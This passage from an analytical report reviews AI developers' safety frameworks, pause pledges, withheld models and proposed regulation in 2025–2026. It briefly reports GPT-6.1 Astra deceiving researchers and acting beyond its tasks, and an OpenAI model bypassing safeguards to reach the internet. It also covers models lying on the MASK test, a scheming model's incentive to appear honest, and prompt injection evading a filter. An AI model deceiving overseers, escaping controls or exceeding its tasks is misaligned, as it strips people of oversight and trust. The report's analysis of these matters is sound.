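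Others were less satisfied. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that OpenAI had neglected basic monitoring before the incident. Forlini wrote on 18 August that it was hard to say whether the new measures were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of what went wrong. Axios pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping.

Four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said that it did not need one. Jared Kaplan's view was that a developer that stopped alone would probably lose relevance. OpenAI paused some of its training alone and still released its most capable model within weeks, but this is only weak evidence against his view, because a partial pause of two weeks is far easier to survive than the pause of perhaps years that Anthropic feared. OpenAI also did not want to keep slowing down alone, and its chief scientist,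 Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate slowdowns across companies and countries.

### The rewrite of the framework

OpenAI announced the rewrite because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and release.

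OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The closest thing to a successor is *Managing frontier AI risk*, an 18 November post about how the company contains, tests and monitors its models from research to release. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate OpenAI document for legal compliance, says the company will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still rating models under the existing version on 22 September, when it classed two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High in cybersecurity and biology.

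On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The evaluators started more than ten weeks after Astra's release, so they had no part in deciding whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI is writing its Critical standard for cybersecurity while already selling a Critical model, Astra. If Astra failed the standard, OpenAI would have to strengthen the model's safeguards or withdraw it, which gives the company a reason to write a standard that Astra passes. OpenAI has since shown that it will sometimes hold a model back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but that decision covered only one model and did not establish the standard.

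In biology, OpenAI can still write the standard before a model reaches the Critical level. Astra fell short of the Critical threshold on all four of OpenAI's current biological tests, though the company describes most of those thresholds as preliminary. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that passes them, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts that helped it expand its list of possible safeguards.

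## Disputed releases and weakened pledges at Google, xAI and Meta

Like OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex, Google and xAI have released models while arguing that one of their own safety rules did not apply. Google's disputes were about whether it had released a new model, and xAI's was about whether a limit on dishonesty covered a model meant for programming. Critics also accuse Google and Meta of retreating from earlier promises to pause.

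### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and soon let the general public use it. It did not publish a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, until mid-April. Google had labelled the release experimental and said it would publish the card when it made the model generally available. It also said it had already tested the model for safety.

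This dispute was more about disclosure than testing. But the "experimental" label did little to limit who could use the model, and such a label doesn't make a model less dangerous. If Larkfield, the fictional company with the pathogen rule, had called its April launch experimental, it could have sold access for weeks before outsiders learned the results of the laboratory study.

### The Deep Think update

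On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 does much more reasoning before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and the ARC Prize Foundation verified the result, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The earlier preview of Deep Think scored 45.1%, at about 100 times the cost of the standard model, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. The share of puzzles Deep Think failed therefore fell from 55% to 15%. Gallagher compares the new score with Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%, but the preview is a fairer comparison.

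Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, then in force, required a risk assessment before or after the first external release of a new frontier model, and likewise for a later version of that model with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Google published no new model card with the update. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's corrected position was that the framework did not technically require anything for the update, but that Google had done extra testing anyway and would share it shortly.

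Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February (SiliconANGLE, *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks*, 2026), and it had its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, subscribers used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

The inference is plausible, since the large jump in reasoning and the new model that followed within days probably had a common source. But the case against Google does not depend on it. Even if Deep Think was only a later version of Gemini 3 Pro, a material increase in performance still required Google to assess it, and the ARC-AGI-2 result is hard to regard as immaterial.

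Google's best defence is that the framework is about severe risks, and a model could get much better at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without becoming any more useful to someone making a weapon. However, Google promoted the update for science, research and engineering, and reported very strong results in competitive programming. Those skills are much closer to the ones that worry safety researchers.

Google had also tested and documented Deep Think separately. In August 2025, it published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for an earlier version. When it launched Gemini 3, it gave Deep Think to safety testers before subscribers, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

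Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, said it "seems nuts" if Google had not produced a card after such a jump. He also pointed out that developers who disclose risks get scrutinised, while those who disclose nothing may avoid scrutiny. OpenAI had published its doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex a week earlier, so critics could quote them.

Competition may have hurried the launch, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both released flagship models on 5 February, but nobody has published direct evidence of this. Waiting for documentation would have delayed the launch by only a week if the Gemini 3.1 Pro card covered the same underlying model. Google may instead have believed that a new mode did not count as a new model.

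Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed on 17 April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the update introduced "material capability change assessments" to help decide whether a new version has gained meaningful capabilities. This addresses the right problem, though it still matters who makes the assessment and what counts as material. A numerical rule would leave less room for argument. For example, Google could promise a new assessment whenever an update fails at least a third fewer problems than its predecessor on any major reasoning test. Deep Think's failures fell by about 72%, so that update would have qualified.

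### How xAI measured dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025. The draft that xAI (2025) released covered only future models "not currently in development", which exempted everything the company was then building. xAI promised an update within three months but took six.

The finished version, which xAI (2025) adopted on 20 August, required a model to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK before it could be deployed. This limit applied to a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, but it was supposed to work like a capability threshold, in that a bad enough score would block a release.

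MASK uses 1,000 questions to check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what it believes, and compare the answers. In one example from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally, it has lied.

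The limit was even looser than it looks, because only an explicit contradiction of a consistent belief counts as a lie, so evasive answers and refusals lower the dishonesty rate. AI Lab Watch notes that Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied on 63% of the questions and answered honestly on only 14%. If Grok 2 had evaded 14 more questions in every hundred instead of lying, it would have met the limit without answering any more questions honestly.

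AI Lab Watch also argued that MASK reveals almost nothing about loss of control, the risk xAI was using it to manage. The test mostly measures whether a model will say false things when its instructions pressure it to. A model secretly pursuing its own goals would have good reason to appear honest in testing and could score very well.

### Grok models above and just below the limit

Six days after adopting the framework, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the framework's limit. xAI's later model cards report another result above the limit and one just below it.

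| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
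| Grok 4.20, several agents | 7 April 2026 | Not reported | Unknown |

xAI wrote that the result for Grok Code Fast 1 did not raise serious concerns, because it had designed the model for programming and did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model was worse than Grok 4 at potentially dangerous tasks. It suggested that its own safety training might have contributed to the high score by teaching the model to answer any request without clear criminal intent.

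The framework's limit had no exception for programming models. xAI also undermined its own argument by noting in the same card that people could use Grok Code Fast 1 for general chat, which was why it had run MASK. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a bigger danger with a programming agent, since it can act as well as talk.

xAI did have one possible defence in the text. The framework's last section allows that, for some types of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". But xAI did not invoke this passage in the card. The framework's example is also much narrower, involving a hacking-capable model released to trusted parties, while xAI sold Grok Code Fast 1 through its business API and outside partners.

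Grok 4 Fast is the clearer breach, although Gallagher's account leaves it out. It was a general-purpose model, so xAI could not use the programming argument. Customers could turn reasoning off to get faster answers, and in that mode the model lied on 63% of the questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) does not mention the limit. xAI found that telling the model to be truthful reduced the rate to 54%, still above the limit. It recommended that customers who needed truthful answers add such an instruction and keep reasoning on.

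In the framework, xAI had also promised to directly instruct its models not to deceive users. The Grok 4 Fast card contradicts itself on whether xAI did this. One passage says that the company had added an honesty instruction, and another says that the instructions it deployed contained nothing explicit about deception.

Grok 4.1 narrowly met the limit in both modes. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists its 49% as the rate of dishonesty, though Gallagher calls it an "honesty rate". On another 1,000 similar questions, chance alone would typically move the score by about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point margin gives little assurance. The rate had risen from 43% for Grok 4. xAI had not promised any safety buffer, so the release complied with the rule.

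Grok 4.20 did much better, with a rate of 27% when it ran as a single agent. xAI also offered a version in which several agents work together, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives no MASK score for it because the test's instructions interfere with those of the individual agents. xAI therefore had no way to tell whether this version stayed within the company's limit.

### The biology limit and the removal of xAI's numbers

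xAI's other numerical limit mattered more for catastrophic risk. It required models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. AI Lab Watch pointed out that xAI did not specify whether this included questions disguised to defeat the safeguards. With Grok 4.1, xAI's filter missed 3% of direct biology requests but 20% of those that used prompt injection, a technique for smuggling in instructions. The model could still have refused some of the requests that got past the filter, so these figures do not prove a breach. They do show how much depended on a detail that the framework left out.

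xAI had already removed other thresholds. Its draft gave example thresholds for tests of dangerous capabilities, and AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4's hacking results were well above them. The August framework contained no such thresholds. The draft was ambiguous about whether they applied before or after safeguards, so this doesn't show that xAI deleted a rule that would have blocked Grok 4.

In December 2025 xAI (2025) revised its framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept both numerical limits. Breaking them could then have legal consequences. Six months later xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that contains no numerical thresholds. xAI now promises to proceed only if it judges, from the evidence as a whole, that the risks are acceptable.

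Commercial pressure does not obviously explain the removal of the MASK limit, because Grok 4.20 had passed easily. There was also a good technical case for dropping it. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a corrected version of the test that does not count obvious role-play as lying, and reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9%. The correction is reasonable, because a model pretending to be a zoo employee is a weak sign of real deception, but the new scores cannot be compared with the old limit.

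But xAI could have set a new limit on the corrected test. It also wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for knowledge useful in making weapons. Since the current framework gives no figures for these thresholds, nobody outside the company can check this claim.

The releases of Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast are stronger evidence that the rule did not constrain xAI. Both finished models exceeded a limit the company had just chosen, and xAI released them without amending the limit. It is harder to tell whether xAI did this to compete or because it never took the test seriously. The framework was only six days old when xAI published the Grok Code Fast 1 card, so the company had little time to learn from experience that the limit was a mistake.

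### The pause pledges at Google and Meta

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google said that if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching a dangerous level unprotected. Meta was blunter in its first framework, from February 2025, saying it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophic outcome if Meta could not reduce the risk.

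Google and Meta have since weakened these promises, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. One of its reviewers judged that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its rules and that Meta had also backslid. Reviewers objected that developers generally no longer had to apply their rules strictly if competitors did not follow similar practices.

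Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, announced in April 2026, expanded the company's coverage of chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, according to CalcSnippets' *Meta’s Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign...* The index's reviewers praised its threat modelling but criticised Meta for not disclosing thresholds and for giving its board no power over deployment decisions.

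There is much less evidence about motives here than for Anthropic's version 3.0, which senior staff explained at length. Insiders at Google and Meta have given no comparable account that would help distinguish competitive pressure from a sincere belief that pausing unilaterally is useless.

By mid-2026, according to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. None offered to pause first, and all wanted other well-resourced developers, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

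### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Five companies answered, but for the first time xAI did not. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

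| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

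The index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The C fits the scale better, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers' main complaint about xAI's framework was that they found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". This complaint matches the record of xAI's Grok releases. At Google, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.

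The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, and Meta's overall grade improved. The grades are a poor measure of whether a company would honor a trigger, because they are based on detail, testing and transparency as well as firm commitments, and a company can drop an expensive promise and still come first.

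The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group, and some indicators reflect its own priorities. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The panel includes eminent computer scientists such as Stuart Russell, but also the founder of Encode, a group whose lawyer had publicly criticised Google and OpenAI. The institute chose the reviewers and keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

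These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against successive versions of the frameworks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents support much of that finding. For Google and Meta, the index's summary attributes it to a single reviewer.

The institute also acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies choose to publish and cannot verify most of their claims. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect xAI's removal of its numerical limits later that month or OpenAI's decision in August to pause some of its training.

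## Models that developers withheld or delayed in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic restricted a powerful model to selected customers, OpenAI cancelled another shortly before its launch, and Anthropic later postponed a training run. These decisions are the best evidence that developers do not always give in to commercial pressure. The companies' managers made them voluntarily, whereas the government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5. No published rule clearly required any of the three decisions, so they are better evidence of how much revenue the companies would give up than of how well the companies' rules work.

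### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

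Anthropic's framework still had no threshold for hacking ability, and the company wrote in the model's system card that its decision to hold the model back did not stem from the framework. Management made the same decision that a cybersecurity threshold would have required.

Anthropic gave up sales by withholding its best model from ordinary customers, who could still use its older models. It set no date for ending the restriction, but wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model.

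### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, where such behaviour would do the most damage.

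It is unclear whether OpenAI's framework required the cancellation. The framework's thresholds concern a model's capabilities, and the problem with GPT-6.1 was its behavior. However, if GPT-6.1 was Critical, like its predecessor, its safeguards had to contain harmful actions by the model itself. A model that deceives its testers could well fail that requirement. OpenAI had published no pass mark, so its leaders had to judge where "the bar" was.

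OpenAI's cancellation is the year's strongest evidence against the dilution argument. The model was weeks from launch, rivals were free to release theirs, and OpenAI was spending far more than it earned. It could have lowered an unpublished standard without outsiders noticing.

OpenAI has not said what the decision cost. GPT-6.1 would have been on sale in October and November, when the company's revenue stalled, so the cancellation may have contributed to the shortfall. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 by late November, so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for a newer flagship model. They also had recent alternatives, since GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

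Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay, but OpenAI moved on to the next version.

OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. An incident had also prompted much of the August pause.

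### Anthropic's delays in November

Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, limited its own staff's use of one of them, and postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He said that, as an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

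Some coverage confused the pretraining delay with the release pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) begins by describing a six-week delay to a model's release, but the six weeks apply to pretraining. The release pause has no fixed length and lasts until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which Amodei wrote were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

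The release pause works much like a capability trigger, since Anthropic held back a more capable model until the better safeguards it needed were ready. But Anthropic itself set the standard and decided that its classifiers had not met it. Management also chose to delay pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had recently decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it then had, and that no incident prompted the delay.

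Anthropic's written promises probably did not apply. It had promised to delay when it has a clear lead, but Amodei described American developers as rarely more than a few months apart. Its earlier commitment to pause until safeguards were ready would have been more relevant. Anthropic removed that commitment in February but was waiting for safeguards nine months later.

The pretraining delay cost Anthropic little immediate revenue because its current models stayed on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic still had to pay for computing, and the $70.7 billion in commitments due over twelve months averages about $8 billion per six weeks. The loss was probably much smaller than that, because only some of the computing would have gone into the postponed run, and Anthropic could use that share to serve customers or improve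 existing models instead.

Moving staff could slow Anthropic for longer than six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Many of them came from the teams that build its models.

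Outsiders cannot easily verify how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later training stages anyway. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would probably lead someone to blow the whistle. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who include METR staff with access similar to employees', may be better able to check.

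Amodei said the delay could continue if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. The people who chose the delay will therefore also decide when to end it, while an expensive training run is on hold.

### How much time the training delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, took this estimate from the group's quantitative model of AI progress, which represents how AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

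The estimate is so small mainly because research continues during the delay. Suppose Larkfield postpones a training run by six weeks while its researchers keep improving their methods. The model it starts in January will be better than the one it would have started in November, so the company makes up most of the lost time. If it stopped research as well, it would lose closer to the full six weeks.

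A waiting period works differently because it can apply to every new model. Researchers have to use the previous model during the wait, so each improvement takes longer to speed up work on the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

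| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

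Lifland's figures for the longer wait, which he describes as highly uncertain, assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over more of the research, but the company has so far promised only an experiment. Gould and Bostock calculate that even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by just four months, because the model that researchers use in the meantime is only slightly worse than the new one.

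Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic's next model may reach customers six weeks late, and some may leave for a rival in that time, while its research loses only a few days. Lifland's estimate also doesn't account for how Anthropic uses the time. The delay does very little to slow AI down, but it could be worth much more than three days if the company used the six weeks to protect its next model from theft.

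### Commercial reasons for restraint

Limiting an expensive model to a few customers can make business sense for a developer with too few chips to serve everyone. This may partly explain the Mythos decision, since Anthropic charged partners five times as much for Mythos as for Opus 4.6 once they had used their free credits. But if Anthropic had only wanted to ration computing, it could have sold the model to anyone willing to pay that price. It instead chose customers who could use the model for defence.

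Restricted access can also be profitable. It gives a developer close relationships with large customers, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell widely is a powerful advertisement for it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, a modest sum for a company of its size. Still, a company interested only in revenue would probably have preferred to sell to the wider market as well as to large customers.

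Liability better explains the GPT-6.1 decision. California was already investigating the Hugging Face incident, and releasing another model that exceeded its instructions could have led to lawsuits. Businesses also would not want to give such a model access to their systems. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) focuses on the model's failure to stay within its tasks, which customers would have noticed quickly. They would be much less likely to notice that an obedient model could help someone design a pathogen. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence about how OpenAI would treat a dangerous model that worked well.

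Anthropic needed to repair its reputation in November. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A few weeks earlier, Democrats had won control of the House of Representatives, and their leader had called AI regulation a priority. Announcing voluntary limits could win back critics and give Anthropic more influence over future laws.

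Amodei openly relies on reputation in what he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best for a leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. He writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed, saying Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

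Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement, which would add roughly $100 billion to a company worth $1.5 trillion. The shares had dipped below their $83 offering price the previous week and reached $98.85 in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence about cause, especially since rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. But the rise counts against the prediction that investors will abandon a developer as soon as it holds a model back. Investors may also have concluded that the delay would cost very little.

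Anthropic's pause in general releases is the hardest of these decisions to explain commercially. Few customers ask for stricter misuse filters, and Anthropic had models it could otherwise have sold. But it had just completed its share sale, so it could afford to wait. OpenAI had less money to spare when it cancelled GPT-6.1, so its decision is better evidence that a developer can hold back a model even when it needs the revenue.

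### Proposals for shared thresholds

Neither company wants to rely on restraint by one developer. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. In his November essay, he rejected a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. However, he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

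A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, illustrated why a developer with these beliefs would keep going. If it thinks things will go well 80% of the time when it builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% of the time when a rival does, it would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But stopping might persuade others to slow down too. If the chance of a good outcome would rise to 95% when everyone slowed down, stopping first would make sense only if it had more than a 57% chance of persuading the others. A binding agreement would remove the uncertainty about whether they would follow. The argument also assumes that the developer is right to trust itself more than its rivals, which every developer can believe about itself.

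OpenAI called for shared rules on the same day as Amodei's essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, Brockman and the company argue for limits on the capability gap between superintelligence and people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles. One calls for "evolving limits" on this gap, and the other would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits.

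His criticism is too strong for the second principle, which would stop a developer that failed the test. But OpenAI hasn't said where the thresholds would be or how a developer would pass. It wants the first test to focus on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so OpenAI could struggle to pass a strict version of this test.

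One way to set the thresholds is by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next, so a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

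Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit but think other ways of slowing AI are better. A developer could cheat by training a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary writing would be infinite, making it appear extremely weak. Auditors would easily catch this trick but might miss subtler ones. Developers could also keep improving a model after pretraining, and Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers this way.

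They also worry about what happens when the limit ends, because researchers would keep finding better training methods while it was in force. A developer that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could use them to catch up very quickly. They also suggest limiting that research and having a third party judge compliance, since Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would.

Amodei wants legislation instead of a voluntary agreement. His proposals include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to improve its successors. He would also slow AI by limiting the computing power spent on AI research or by blocking models that pass capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI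 model over safety concerns*). He prefers blocking models because it rewards developers for making them safer. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted.

Lifland prefers limits on computing power. Amodei's approach requires someone to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra were about such judgements. An inspector could check compliance with a limit on computing power without making that judgement. But the limit would slow safe and dangerous capabilities research alike, so developers would have less to gain from better safeguards. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows, and would therefore require an international agreement.

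### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they sell, even if each company could lawfully set the same limit alone. Anthropic can postpone its own training run, but if it agreed with OpenAI and Google that all three would wait, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to deny them better products.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since competitors can hold the same opinion without coordinating. The companies also kept releasing models, which makes an agreement to slow down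 harder to prove. Plaintiffs could challenge a signed commitment to shared thresholds much more easily.

Safety might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because price competition could lead to dangerous buildings. AI developers could reply that a shared testing standard still lets them compete on price and quality, but that argument would be weaker if they agreed to stop training altogether.

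Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer for companies to share test results or agree on how to measure a threshold. An agreement to hold back finished models would be riskier because it directly limits what customers can buy. A law requiring every developer to wait would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the government and would not need to make an agreement with their rivals.

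## Laws and government orders that bind developers

No law yet requires every frontier developer to pause when its models reach a given capability. California, New York and the European Union require developers to write and follow safety frameworks, which makes any capability triggers in those frameworks legally binding. The US government intervened more directly in June 2026, when it cut off access to two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

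Suppose a law required Larkfield, the invented company with the pathogen rule, to follow that rule. If Larkfield launched in April without waiting for the hired attackers to fail, a state attorney general could seek a fine. Without the law, only customers, staff and critics could punish the company. Larkfield would also break the law if it lied about the attackers' results. But the attorney general could enforce only what Larkfield had written, so a rule that merely promised to "consider" a delay would leave very little to enforce.

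### California, New York and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies after testing, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house.

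SB 53 sets no capability threshold and requires no pause. If a developer's own framework promises a pause, breaking that promise violates the law, but the only penalty is monetary, at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, but nobody has to approve the justification. Larkfield could apparently raise its threshold on 25 March, launch on 1 April, and publish its reasons on 24 April.

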